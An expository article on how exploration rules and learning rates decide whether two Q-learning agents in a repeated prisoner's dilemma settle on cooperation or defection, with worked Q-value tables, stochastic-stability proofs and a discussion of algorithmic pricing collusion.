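# How exploration rates decide whether epsilon-greedy learners end in cooperation or defection

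## Two learners, a prisoner's dilemma and random exploration

Epsilon-greedy Q-learning lets a computer program learn from experience which action yields the highest reward. The program keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes one at random. These random moves, called exploration, provide information about actions the program would otherwise neglect. Proofs show that Q-learning finds the best action for a single program in a stable environment. When two such programs play a game against each other, each one's payoffs depend on what the other has learned so far, which makes the outcome much harder to predict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Some pairs of learners end up cooperating in this game and others defecting, depending largely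 on how often they explore and how far they revise their estimates after each round.

Economists study the question because firms increasingly let learning software set their prices. Two sellers who can each charge a high or a low price face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. If their programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms, customers pay more, and current antitrust law most likely permits this, as Meylahn and Schäfer write in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026).

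### The game

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains the letters used for the four payoffs: R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, P the punishment each gets when both defect, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects alone, and S the "sucker" payoff of a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The example here uses T = 14, R = 10, P = 3 and S = 0.

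| | Learner 2 cooperates | Learner 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner 1 cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Learner 1 defects** | 14, 0 | 3, 3 |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, 14 rather than 10 if the other cooperates and 3 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Some authors, including Waltman and Kaymak (2006) in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, also require T + S to lie between 2P and 2R, so that taking turns at defecting is worse for the pair than steady cooperation but better than steady defection. The example meets this condition because 14 lies between 6 and 20.

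Repeating the game normally adds other equilibria, because a player who remembers a defection can punish it later, and the prospect of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile. A stateless learner cannot respond to what its opponent did in the previous round, because it has only one estimate for each action and no record of past play. Waltman and Kaymak point out that this leaves defection by both players in every round as the only equilibrium of the repeated game, so cooperation looks hardest to achieve in the stateless case. A memory-one learner, the kind that Meylahn and Schäfer study, has a separate pair of estimates for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With eight estimates instead of two, it can cooperate after one outcome and defect after another.

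### The learning rule

The estimate attached to an action is its Q-value. After a stateless learner has taken action a and received a payoff, it revises Q(a) by the rule

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α [payoff + δ max Q]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way each update moves the old estimate toward the new evidence. At α = 0.05 the estimate moves a twentieth of the way, and at α = 1 the new evidence replaces it. The last term represents the future and is the highest of the learner's current Q-values multiplied by a discount factor δ, the weight on the next period's payoff relative to the present one.

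Waltman and Kaymak set δ to zero, arguing that a stateless learner's current action cannot change the situation it will face next. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, use a positive δ, as many simulation studies do. One effect of this choice is to change the scale of the Q-values. Under uninterrupted mutual cooperation, Q(C) approaches R/(1 − δ), which in the example is 10 when δ = 0 and 100 when δ = 0.9.

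The rule updates only the Q-value of the chosen action. The other action keeps the Q-value it had after its last trial, however long ago that was and however much the opponent has changed since. This causes most of the odd behaviour of paired learners.

The second half of the algorithm, the ε-greedy rule, uses the Q-values to choose moves. The greedy action is the one with the highest current Q-value. A learner takes it with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action uniformly at random. With two actions, half of those random picks are the greedy action. The learner therefore plays its greedy action with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other action, an exploratory move, with probability ε/2.

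Because the two learners explore independently, one departing alone from its greedy action is far more common than both departing together. At ε = 0.1, both play greedily in 90.25% of rounds, exactly one departs in 9.5%, and both depart in 0.25%. At ε = 0.001, a lone departure is about 4,000 times as likely as a joint one. These probabilities don't depend on the size of the difference in Q-values, so an ε-greedy learner is as likely to try a much worse action as one that is almost as good as its greedy action. Under Boltzmann exploration, the main alternative, a learner tries an action less often the lower its Q-value.

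To see what an exploratory defection does, suppose the learners play a few rounds with the example payoffs, α = 0.5 and δ = 0. Both have been cooperating for a long time, so Q(C) = 10, and each last tried defection when the other was also defecting, so Q(D) = 3.

| Round | Learner 1 plays | Learner 2 plays | Learner 1: Q(C), Q(D) | Learner 2: Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10, 3 | 10, 3 |
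| 1 | D (exploratory) | C | 10, 8.5 | 5, 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 10, 8.5 | 7.5, 3 |
| 3 | D (exploratory) | C | 10, 11.25 | 3.75, 3 |

In round 1, learner 1 explores by defecting and receives 14, so its Q(D) rises from 3 to 8.5, halfway to 14. Learner 2 receives 0 for cooperating, and its Q(C) drops from 10 to 5. Neither greedy action changes, so both cooperate in round 2. Learner 2's Q(C) starts to recover, but learner 1's Q(D) stays at 8.5 because learner 1 did not defect. In round 3, learner 1 explores by defecting again, which raises its Q(D) above 10 and makes defection its greedy action. Learner 2's Q(C) has fallen to 3.75, and its greedy action will also switch to defection if it receives 0 for cooperating in the next round.

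If both learners had explored in round 1, each would have received 3 for defecting. This matches their existing Q-values, so nothing would have changed. A learner discovers the temptation payoff only when it defects while the other cooperates.

The learning rate determines how many lone defections it takes to raise Q(D) from 3 to above 10. At α = 0.5, two are enough. At α = 0.05, it takes twenty, because each one closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap to 14. With ε = 0.1, learner 1 defects alone about once in 21 rounds, so twenty lone defections take about 420 rounds if nothing else changes the estimates.

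### Why guarantees for a single learner fail

Waltman and Kaymak list the conditions under which Q-learning is proven to converge to the correct values with probability 1. The payoff and the next situation must depend only on the current situation and the learner's own action, by a rule that does not change. The learner must store each value separately in a table, keep trying every action, and lower its learning rate suitably over time.

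A second learner breaks the condition about an unchanging rule. With ε = 0.1 again, cooperating against an opponent whose greedy action is to cooperate earns 9.5 a round on average, and defecting earns 13.45. Against an opponent whose greedy action is to defect, cooperating earns 0.5 and defecting 3.55. Defection earns more in both cases, so a learner facing either opponent forever would end up defecting. But if the opponent changes, the learner can end up comparing the 9.5 it recorded for cooperation while the opponent was cooperating with the 3.55 it recorded for defection while the opponent was defecting. Cooperation then looks far better. Both figures were accurate when recorded, but comparing them is misleading because the opponent's greedy action was different each time.

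Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace the problem to how the learners estimate payoffs. A learner's Q-values are a function of its own actions only, but its payoffs also depend on the opponent's actions, which it does not observe. It would still converge on the best response to a fixed opponent, but this is not guaranteed when all the players are learning.

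In Waltman and Kaymak's simulations of firms choosing how much to produce, the learners came to cooperate, though usually not to the full extent possible. Waltman and Kaymak contrast this result with an argument that learners must reach the Nash equilibrium if they settle at all. According to this argument, once both learners have stopped changing, each faces a stable environment, where Q-learning finds the best response. Each must therefore be playing a best response to the other, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. Some earlier experiments did fit the argument, with learners without memory always ending in defection.

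The gap in the argument is its requirement that a learner keep trying every action. If exploration has stopped, a learner with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 3 cooperates forever and never finds out that defecting against its cooperative partner would bring 14. Its environment is stable, but its estimate of defection stays wrong. If exploration continues, the learner corrects the estimate, but then the learners are still changing, so the argument's first premise is false.

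### Three meanings of "settling"

Researchers use three definitions of where a pair of learners ends up, and the same two algorithms can end in cooperation under one definition and in defection under another.

Many simulations gradually lower ε towards zero. Once exploration ends, greedy play leads the learners to an absorbing state, where their Q-values no longer change. Xu and Zhao prove that, for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, stateless learners who do not explore always end up playing the same action as each other, and that this can be any of the available actions. If one learner cooperates while the other defects, the cooperator's Q(C) falls towards the sucker payoff until its Q(D) is higher and it switches to defection. Mutual cooperation is stable if each learner's Q(C) equals R/(1 − δ) and exceeds its Q(D).

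The outcome that play settles into therefore depends on the Q-values the learners hold when exploration ends. If exploration ends after round 1 of the table above, the pair cooperates from then on. If it ends after round 3, the pair goes through several reversals under greedy play alone, then settles into permanent mutual defection from round 10. Waltman and Kaymak measured such outcomes in runs of 500,000 rounds, with ε falling below 1% by the end. For the payoffs T = 10, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, both learners were cooperating in the final round in 48 of 50 runs at α = 0.05, in 30 at α = 0.2, in one at α = 0.5 and in none at α = 1.

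To find the long-run limit, the theorist first holds the exploration rate ε constant within a run. As long as ε is above zero, some sequence of exploratory moves can take the learners out of any state, meaning any combination of Q-values. Over an unlimited run, the pair spends a fixed share of its time in each state, and Xu and Zhao show that these shares do not depend on where the learners started. The theorist calculates the shares for a given ε, then lets ε shrink towards zero. States that keep a positive share in this limit are called stochastically stable. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, takes a limit of this sort and derives a formula in the learning rate and the payoffs, separating the cases that lead to cooperation from those that lead to defection.

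The limit takes time to infinity before it takes the exploration rate to zero, so the learners always make enough exploratory moves to leave a fragile state. In a simulation with a falling exploration rate, they may not. The limit also does not show how long they take to leave. At ε = 0.00001, the two learners together make about one exploratory move per 100,000 rounds, so a run as long as those of Waltman and Kaymak would contain around five.

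One can also hold ε fixed at a realistic level and measure the share of time the learners cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer argue for this measure because firms have reason to keep their pricing algorithms exploring as demand shifts and competitors adapt, and an algorithm that never stops exploring never converges. They add that the harm to consumers depends on how long a high price lasts as well as on how high it is.

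In Banchio and Mantegazza's basic simulation, two stateless learners play 100,000 rounds with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. Cooperation is measured as the fraction of the last 20,000 rounds in which it has the higher Q-value. This measure counts greedy actions, so it slightly overstates how often the learners actually cooperate. At ε = 0.1, even when cooperation is the greedy action for both learners, they fail to cooperate jointly in almost one round in ten.

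Other studies look at payoffs. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) runs stateless learners at a constant exploration rate and converts their average long-run payoffs over 100 runs into an index of collusion. In the example game at ε = 0.1, learners earn about 9.7 each per round when cooperation is the greedy action for both, and about 3.4 when defection is. An average of 6.5 could therefore mean that every pair alternates between the two, or that half the pairs keep cooperation as their greedy action throughout and the other half keep defection.

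## Proofs that rare random exploration selects defection

If two stateless ε-greedy learners explore rarely enough and play a prisoner's dilemma for long enough, they spend almost all their time defecting. Waltman and Kaymak proved this in 2006 for learners with a learning rate of α = 1. Dolgopolov extended the result to other learning rates, and Xu and Zhao extended it to games with many actions and to learners with a positive discount factor. The result holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S, so how much more a learner gains by defecting than by cooperating doesn't affect the long-run outcome.

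Rare exploration selects defection because learners exploring one at a time can end mutual cooperation but not mutual defection. Mutual defection ends only if both learners explore in the same round, which almost never happens when ε is small.

The proofs use stochastic stability, a method from evolutionary game theory. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), Foster and Young defined stability for systems under continual random shocks and showed that it differs from being an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed that every player errs with the same fixed probability ε in each period, as did Young in a separate paper. Norman (2003) explains in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that this assumption reduces the analysis to counting mutations, the errors needed to move from one state to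 another. For ε-greedy learners, the mutations are exploratory moves.

These economists wanted to know which of several equilibria a population would end up in. The problem is slightly different for Q-learners, because mutual cooperation can persist among them even when it isn't an equilibrium.

### Where greedy play comes to rest

When two learners never explore, their four Q-values determine both greedy actions, the actions determine the payoffs, and the payoffs determine the next four Q-values. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. Xu and Zhao let each Q-value take only finitely many values, as it does in a computer with limited numerical precision. A Q-value that keeps closing half the gap to 10 then reaches 10 after a finite number of rounds.

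With the example payoffs and δ = 0, this chain has two kinds of absorbing state. In mutual cooperation, both learners have Q(C) = 10 and a lower Q(D). In mutual defection, both have Q(D) = 3 and a lower Q(C). Each kind includes many states, because the unused action's Q-value can lie anywhere below the greedy action's. For example, one cooperating pair may have Q(D) at 3 and another may have it at 9.9. Both pairs behave identically until a learner explores, but cooperation is much closer to breaking down in the second pair.

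Greedy play always ends in one of these states because it cannot cycle forever. A learner drops its greedy action only when that action's Q-value has fallen below the other action's. The other Q-value was the lower of the two when the learner adopted the greedy action, and it has not changed since, because the learner updates only the action it takes. An action's Q-value is therefore lower when the learner drops the action than when it adopted it. A permanent cycle would have to raise that Q-value again, which greedy play cannot do. Xu and Zhao give a separate argument for exact ties.

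Mutual cooperation would not be absorbing if the learners also updated the values of actions they did not take. A learner could do this if it saw its opponent's move and could work out what each of its own actions would have earned. While both players cooperated, it would move Q(D) towards 14 without ever defecting, and it would soon switch to defection. Xu and Zhao prove that greedy play with this kind of updating, called synchronous updating, always ends at the Nash equilibrium.

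### Counting exploratory moves

To work out how the long-run share of time that exploring learners spend in each state changes as ε shrinks, theorists count the exploratory moves each transition requires. The count is 0 for a round of greedy play, 1 for a round in which one learner explores, and 2 for a round in which both explore. The count for a longer route is the sum over its rounds.

The probability of a route that requires k random exploratory moves is roughly proportional to ε to the power k. Dividing ε by ten makes a route that requires one such move about ten times rarer and a route that requires two about a hundred times rarer. For small enough ε, this difference outweighs any fixed numerical factor, so only the number of exploratory moves matters in the limit as ε approaches zero.

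Young's theorem uses the resistance of routes between absorbing states to predict which of those states are stochastically stable. A tree for an absorbing state is a set of arrows between absorbing states in which every other state has exactly one outgoing arrow and following the arrows always leads to the chosen state. Each arrow has the resistance of the lowest-resistance route from its start to its end, and the tree's resistance is the sum over its arrows. The stochastically stable states are those whose lowest-resistance tree has the smallest total of any state's. They tend to be easy to reach and hard to leave.

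### How cooperation breaks down

In this example, the effects of isolated exploratory moves accumulate. Both learners start with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 3, and the learning rate α is 0.5. Learner 1 explores by defecting in rounds 1 and 1,000, and all other moves are greedy.

| Round | Learner 1 plays | Learner 2 plays | Learner 1: Q(C), Q(D) | Learner 2: Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10, 3 | 10, 3 |
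| 1 | D (exploratory) | C | 10, 8.5 | 5, 3 |
| 2 to 999 | C | C | 10, 8.5 | back to 10, 3 |
| 1,000 | D (exploratory) | C | 10, 11.25 | 5, 3 |
| 1,001 | D | C | 10, 12.63 | 2.5, 3 |
| 1,002 | D | D | 10, 7.81 | 2.5, 3 |
| 1,003 | C | D | 5, 7.81 | 2.5, 8.5 |
| 1,004 | D | D | 5, 5.41 | 2.5, 5.75 |
| 1,005 | D | D | 5, 4.20 | 2.5, 4.38 |
| 1,006 | C | D | 2.5, 4.20 | 2.5, 9.19 |
| 1,007 | D | D | 2.5, 3.60 | 2.5, 6.09 |
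| Much later | D | D | 2.5, 3 | 2.5, 3 |

Learner 1's Q(D) keeps its gain from the first defection through nearly 1,000 rounds of cooperation, so a second defection is enough to make defection Learner 1's greedy action. Learner 2 then receives 0 for cooperating in round 1,001, which lowers its Q(C) to 2.5, and it starts to defect as well.

Learner 1 briefly returns to cooperation in round 1,003 because defecting earned it 14 two rounds earlier but now earns only 3, while its Q(C) is still 10. But cooperating against a defector earns 0, and after a second failed attempt in round 1,006, its Q(C) is too low for it to try again. Learner 2 never returns to cooperation because it switched to defection only after its Q(C) had fallen below 3, and its Q(D) never falls below 3 since defecting always earns at least that much.

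The time between the two exploratory moves doesn't matter, because Q(D) does not fall back to 3 between them. If it did, the moves would have to happen close together, an event of order ε². Escaping cooperation would then be about as rare as escaping defection, and far rarer at α = 0.05, where it takes twenty lone defections to lift Q(D) above 10. Defection wins because the exploratory moves that end cooperation can be any number of rounds apart.

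Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, made the same point about evolutionary models in general, that change is faster when it can proceed in small steps between intermediate steady states. Ellison's test for long-run stability, which Norman sets out, compares two numbers. The radius of a state is the smallest number of mutations that can take the system out of its basin of attraction, the set of states from which greedy play leads back to it. The modified coradius is the number of mutations on the easiest route to the state from the least favourable starting point, minus the radius of each intermediate steady state the route passes through. A state whose radius exceeds its modified coradius is the only stochastically stable state.

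At α = 0.5, the route to defection in the table has two mutations and one pause, at a state with a radius of 1. Subtracting that radius from the number of mutations gives a modified coradius of 1. At α = 0.05, the route has twenty mutations and nineteen such pauses, so the modified coradius is again 1. The set of mutual-defection states has a radius of 2, which exceeds the modified coradius, so defection passes the test at both learning rates.

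In both cases, the same test gives a bound of order 1/ε on the expected wait before the pair reaches defection. The order is the same whether the escape needs two lone defections or twenty. Xu and Zhao point out that this theory cannot be used to distinguish one set of Q-learning parameters from another, and they use simulations to measure how long cooperation lasts.

### Why defection is harder to leave

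Suppose the pair has reached mutual defection with Q(C) = 2.5 and Q(D) = 3 for both learners. If learner 1 explores by cooperating, it receives 0 and its Q(C) drops to 1.25. Learner 2 receives 14 for defecting, so its Q(D) rises to 8.5 and then falls back to 3 over the following rounds. Defection remains the greedy action for both. Each further lone attempt at cooperation brings the explorer's Q(C) closer to 0, so the same lone exploration that undermines cooperation strengthens defection. Enough of these attempts bring the pair to what Xu and Zhao call the Nash state. With δ = 0, both learners then have Q(C) = 0 and Q(D) = 3, the payoffs each action earns against a defector.

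If both learners cooperate in the same round, each receives 10. At α = 0.5, each Q(C) rises from 0 to 5, above the 3 recorded for defection, and both keep cooperating until Q(C) reaches 10, which returns them to the state at the start of the table. They must cooperate in the same round, because a learner that cooperates one round after the other does so against a defector and receives 0. Exploration leads both to cooperate in the same round with probability ε²/4, or on average once in four million rounds at ε = 0.001.

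With a lower learning rate, such as α = 0.05, one joint exploratory move raises Q(C) from 0 to only 0.5, and it takes seven to raise it past 3. Each time a learner cooperates alone, its Q(C) falls by 5%. At ε = 0.001, each learner cooperates alone about 2,000 times for every joint move, so the gain from one joint move has almost entirely disappeared before the next.

Young's trees combine the two halves of the argument. To keep the diagram small, we include only three situations at α = 0.5: fresh cooperation, where both learners have Q(D) = 3; weakened cooperation, where learner 1's Q(D) has risen to 8.5; and mutual defection. Moving from fresh to weakened cooperation takes one exploratory move, moving from weakened cooperation to defection takes one more, and returning from defection to fresh cooperation takes two.

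| Tree leading to | Arrows | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | fresh → weakened (1), weakened → defection (1) | 2 |
| Fresh cooperation | weakened → defection (1), defection → fresh (2) | 3 |
| Weakened cooperation | defection → fresh (2), fresh → weakened (1) | 3 |

Defection's tree has the lowest resistance, 1 less than that of either cooperative state. The long-run share of time spent in either cooperative state therefore shrinks in proportion to ε and vanishes as ε approaches zero.

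### From full updates to partial ones

Waltman and Kaymak's proof covers the case α = 1, in which each Q-value is the last payoff the learner received from that action. Q(C) can then only be R or S, and Q(D) can only be P or T. These values and the actions the learners have just taken give a Markov chain with 16 states, few enough for Waltman and Kaymak to solve directly.

At α = 1, a lone defection ends cooperation. The explorer receives T, which exceeds its Q(C) of R, so it defects again. Its partner receives S, which is below its Q(D) of P, so it starts defecting too. They both then receive P. The explorer still has R recorded for cooperation, so it cooperates, receives S and returns to defection for good. Each step follows from T > R > P > S alone, so the result holds for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

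In the limit, the learners spend time in only two of the 16 states, one of settled cooperation and one of settled defection. In each round, the pair leaves cooperation with probability of about ε and leaves defection with probability ε²/4. These rates imply that the learners cooperate in about ε/4 of all rounds. At ε = 0.01, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average before the pair leaves it, and defection lasts about 40,000, so the learners cooperate about 0.25% of the time.

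It was less clear whether the theorem applies to more realistic learners, since few programmers would set α = 1. In Waltman and Kaymak's own simulations with T = 10, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, nearly all pairs ended up cooperating at α = 0.05. Raising P to 2 cut the number of cooperating pairs at that learning rate to 13 out of 50. In two further games with R = 6, no pair cooperated at any of the four learning rates tested. Waltman and Kaymak regarded their theory as quite robust, though they noted that a lower learning rate made cooperation somewhat easier.

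A proof for α below 1 must also account for exploration by learner 2, which the earlier table leaves out. Suppose each learner has made one lone defection, so that both are cooperating with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 8.5. Learner 1 now explores by defecting again, with α = 0.5 as before.

| Round | Learner 1 plays | Learner 2 plays | Learner 1: Q(C), Q(D) | Learner 2: Q(C), Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
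| Start | | | 10, 8.5 | 10, 8.5 |
| 1 | D (exploratory) | C | 10, 11.25 | 5, 8.5 |
| 2 | D | D | 10, 7.13 | 5, 5.75 |
| 3 | C | D | 5, 7.13 | 5, 9.88 |
| 4 | D | D | 5, 5.06 | 5, 6.44 |
| 5 | D | D | 5, 4.03 | 5, 4.72 |
| 6 | C | C | 7.5, 4.03 | 7.5, 4.72 |

Learner 2 switches to defection immediately, while its Q(C) is still 5. Mutual defection then lowers both Q(D) values below 5, and both learners return to cooperation in round 6. In the earlier table, the same exploratory defection ended cooperation.

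Lambin observed in 2024 that one player's deviation can break any outcome except the Nash equilibrium. Xu and Zhao object that two learners might still move from one cooperative state to another without ever reaching lasting defection. A complete proof must therefore show that successive lone deviations eventually lead to the equilibrium.

In the example, the rebound has lowered learner 2's Q(D) from 8.5 to 4.72. If learner 1 now makes two more lone defections, with time for learner 2's Q(C) to recover in between, learner 2 switches to defection only once its Q(C) has fallen to 2.5. This time, the pair settles into permanent mutual defection.

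Dolgopolov (2024) proved the general result for the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) describes as a full characterisation of the stochastically stable states. Under ε-greedy exploration, the only stable outcome is for both learners to defect. Dolgopolov also gives a formula, relating the learning rate to the payoffs, that separates cooperation from defection, but according to Conjeaud cooperation is possible only under logit (Boltzmann) exploration. For ε-greedy learners, the learning rate can change how long cooperation lasts but not which outcome prevails in the limit.

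The 48 cooperating pairs in Waltman and Kaymak's simulations at α = 0.05 do not show that the long-run prediction fails at low learning rates. If the learners had kept exploring at a tiny constant rate, those pairs would eventually have come to defect almost all the time. But at a constant rate as high as ε = 0.1, both learners explore at the same time often enough that the limit may be a poor guide.

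### Many prices and a positive discount factor

Xu and Zhao prove the result for a wider class of games, which they call Bertrand-style games after the economic model in which the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The two players choose from a ranked list of actions, such as prices. If both choose the same action, they earn more the higher it is. A player who chooses a higher action than the opponent gets the same low payoff however large the gap. When both choose the same action and it isn't the lowest, either player could earn more by switching alone to some lower action. A player never earns less when the opponent chooses a higher action.

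The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest such game. Defection is the low action, cooperation is the high action, and S is the losing payoff. The class also includes price competition between sellers of identical goods, and first-price and second-price auctions, where a low bid corresponds to a high price.

Sellers who never explore can stay at any shared price forever. Xu and Zhao prove in Theorem 1 that with ε-greedy exploration, the only stochastically stable state is the one in which both players choose the lowest action. Their proof holds for any learning rate above 0 and up to 1, even if the learners' rates differ, and for any discount factor of at least 0 and below 1.

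In the prisoner's dilemma, the stable state has Q(D) = P/(1 − δ) and Q(C) = S + δP/(1 − δ). With the example payoffs and δ = 0.9, these are 30 and 27. A positive discount factor doesn't remove the pull towards defection. Under settled cooperation Q(C) is 100, and each lone defection moves Q(D) towards 14 + 0.9 × 100 = 104, so enough of them will lift Q(D) above Q(C).

With many prices, a simple undercutting argument does not prove that sellers using Q-learning will reach the lowest price. The argument is that one seller tries a lower price, wins the market and keeps the price, and the other, having lost its customers, eventually goes lower still. This can fail because a low price may have a Q-value higher than the return it actually yields.

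Suppose a market has one unit of demand and no production costs, and two sellers share it at a price of 0.8. Each earns 0.4 per round, so with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 the Q-value of this price is 4. If one seller explores by charging 0.2, it takes the whole market but earns only 0.2. The update still moves the Q-value of the low price towards 0.2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8, which is the discounted total for a seller that charges 0.2 once and then goes back to earning 0.4 per round. A seller that charged 0.2 in every round would earn only 2, even if it took the whole market each time.

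Once the rival's undercutting has pushed the Q-value for a price of 0.8 below the inflated Q-value for 0.2, the seller may switch to 0.2. Even if it then wins every round, the Q-value for 0.2 falls from near 3.8 towards 2. When that drops below the Q-value for some higher price, say a Q-value of 3, the seller raises its price. If the rival does too, both are charging high prices again and undercutting resumes. This resembles what economists call an Edgeworth cycle, a series of gradual price cuts followed by a sudden increase.

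The rebound returns prices to their starting point, but the Q-values have moved closer to those of the Nash state. An order based on prices alone would miss this change. The seller adopted the price of 0.2 when its Q-value was about 3.8 and abandoned it when its Q-value was about 3. By the argument that rules out endless cycles of greedy play, an action always loses value between the time a learner adopts it and the time the learner drops it.

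Xu and Zhao therefore rank the absorbing states by their Q-values first. One player does all the exploring. The second player loses sales to the explorer, and its Q-values fall. A state counts as closer to the Nash state if the second player has lower Q-values for the lowest prices. If these are equal, the state with the lower shared price is closer. If the prices are equal too, the closer state is the one in which the explorer has a higher Q-value for the price it will use to undercut.

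Both prisoner's dilemma tables fit this scheme, with learner 1 as the explorer. In the first, learner 1's Q(D) rises from 3 to 8.5 while the pair keeps cooperating, and then both settle on defection, the lower action. In the second, the rebound lowers learner 2's Q(D) from 8.5 to 4.72. Xu and Zhao prove that a single well-chosen exploratory move can always take the pair to a state closer to the Nash state. There are finitely many states and each of these moves strictly lowers the rank, so a chain of them must end with both players at the lowest action. Single exploratory moves then adjust the remaining Q-values one at a time.

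The proof concludes by applying Young's theorem. For any state other than the Nash state, the minimum-resistance tree leading to it can be redirected along this chain to lead to the Nash state instead. The redirected tree drops the arrow out of the Nash state, which had a resistance of at least 2, and adds an arrow out of the old destination with a resistance of 1. Every other new arrow has a resistance of 1, no more than the one it replaces. The tree leading to the Nash state therefore has a total resistance at least 1 lower, so no other state can be stochastically stable.

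Real exploration usually departs from the chain in the proof. Both players explore, and trying an unprofitable low price while prices are high can inflate that price's Q-value again. This undoes some of the progress and can delay the outcome enormously. The limit stays the same because the chain in the proof, however unlikely, has positive probability, so learners who play forever will eventually follow one like it.

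The theorem does not cover many real markets, since a seller with a slightly higher price usually keeps some of its customers. Xu and Zhao say that a companion paper extends the analysis to such markets and to firms that compete by choosing quantities. In these settings, greedy play can settle with the two firms taking different actions, which complicates the argument.

### A counterexample and a condition on exploration

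Xu and Zhao also correct Dolgopolov's broader claim about games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Dolgopolov stated that in all such games greedy Q-learning ends in a state that no longer changes. Xu and Zhao give this counterexample, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
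|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **a2** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player always does better with a1 and the column player always does better with b3, so the solution is a1 and b3. But suppose the column player has a Q-value of 2 for both b1 and b2 and only 1 for b3. Then it never tries b3 and picks between the other two at random. Both earn it 2 against a1, so its Q-values never change and the tie remains. The row player keeps choosing a1 and sometimes receives 3 and sometimes 2, so its Q-value for a1 fluctuates between 2 and 3 forever.

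The counterexample depends on the exact tie between b1 and b2. It doesn't affect the result for the prisoner's dilemma, because Xu and Zhao prove separately that greedy play always settles in that game.

A more important limitation is Xu and Zhao's assumption about how learners explore. A learner may try a bad action ten times less often than a good one, but the ratio must stay within fixed bounds as ε shrinks. Each exploratory move then has a probability of order ε, so routes can still be compared by counting exploratory moves.

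Norman recounts a 1996 result by Bergin and Lipman that stochastic stability can be made to select any strict Nash equilibrium of a game if the probability of a mutation may depend on the current state without restriction. A state that takes only one mutation to leave can outlast one that takes two if that single mutation is rare enough. This is possible for Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration, because they become less likely to try defection as its Q-value drops further below that of cooperation.

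## Proofs that payoff-sensitive exploration can select cooperation

Rare exploration leads ε-greedy learners to defect, but it can lead other learners to cooperate in the same game because they try different actions when they explore. A learner that avoids actions with low Q-values will seldom defect while cooperation has a much higher Q-value, and this can make cooperation harder to leave than defection.

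Waltman and Kaymak proved that payoff-sensitive exploration can select cooperation alongside their ε-greedy theorem. They kept the stateless learners, the learning rate of 1 and the discount factor of 0, and replaced only the exploration rule.

### Boltzmann exploration

A learner that uses Boltzmann exploration chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and τ > 0 is a parameter called the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost at random. As the temperature falls towards zero, its behaviour approaches greedy play.

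With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the Q-values and the temperature τ. If the gap is g, the learner takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(g/τ)), which is close to exp(−g/τ) when τ is small. With the example payoffs and τ = 1, a learner with Q(C) = 10 and Q(D) = 3 defects in about 0.09% of rounds. A learner with Q(D) = 3 and Q(C) = 0 has a smaller gap and cooperates in about 4.7% of rounds. Halving τ makes the first learner's defections about 1,100 times rarer, but the second learner's cooperation only about 19 times rarer.

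Xu and Zhao put the two exploration rules on the same scale by defining ε as exp(−1/τ). Every exploratory move under the ε-greedy rule then has a probability of about ε. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability is about ε to the power g, where g is the gap between the Q-values of the best action and the chosen one. Two moves against small gaps can therefore be more likely than one move against a large gap.

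### The payoff condition for cooperation

At α = 1 and δ = 0, each learner in settled cooperation has Q(C) = R and Q(D) = P. A single defection by either learner ends cooperation, at a loss of R − P in Q-value. In settled defection, each learner has Q(C) = S and Q(D) = P, and defection ends only if both cooperate in the same round. Each learner loses P − S by cooperating, and because the learners explore independently, the losses add up to 2(P − S). Greedy play then completes either transition with no further loss.

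| | Cost under ε-greedy exploration | Cost under Boltzmann exploration | Boltzmann cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaving cooperation** (one learner defects) | 1 | R − P | 7 |
| **Leaving defection** (both learners cooperate) | 2 | 2(P − S) | 6 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the pair spends almost all its time in whichever state costs more to leave. Waltman and Kaymak's theorem is that Boltzmann learners end in mutual cooperation if and only if

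R − P > 2(P − S).

With T = 14, R = 10, P = 3 and S = 0, the comparison is 7 against 6, so Boltzmann learners end in cooperation. ε-greedy learners with the same payoffs end in defection. If the two sides of the comparison are equal, the pair cooperates a third of the time, because either learner can end cooperation alone, so the pair leaves cooperation at twice the rate it leaves defection.

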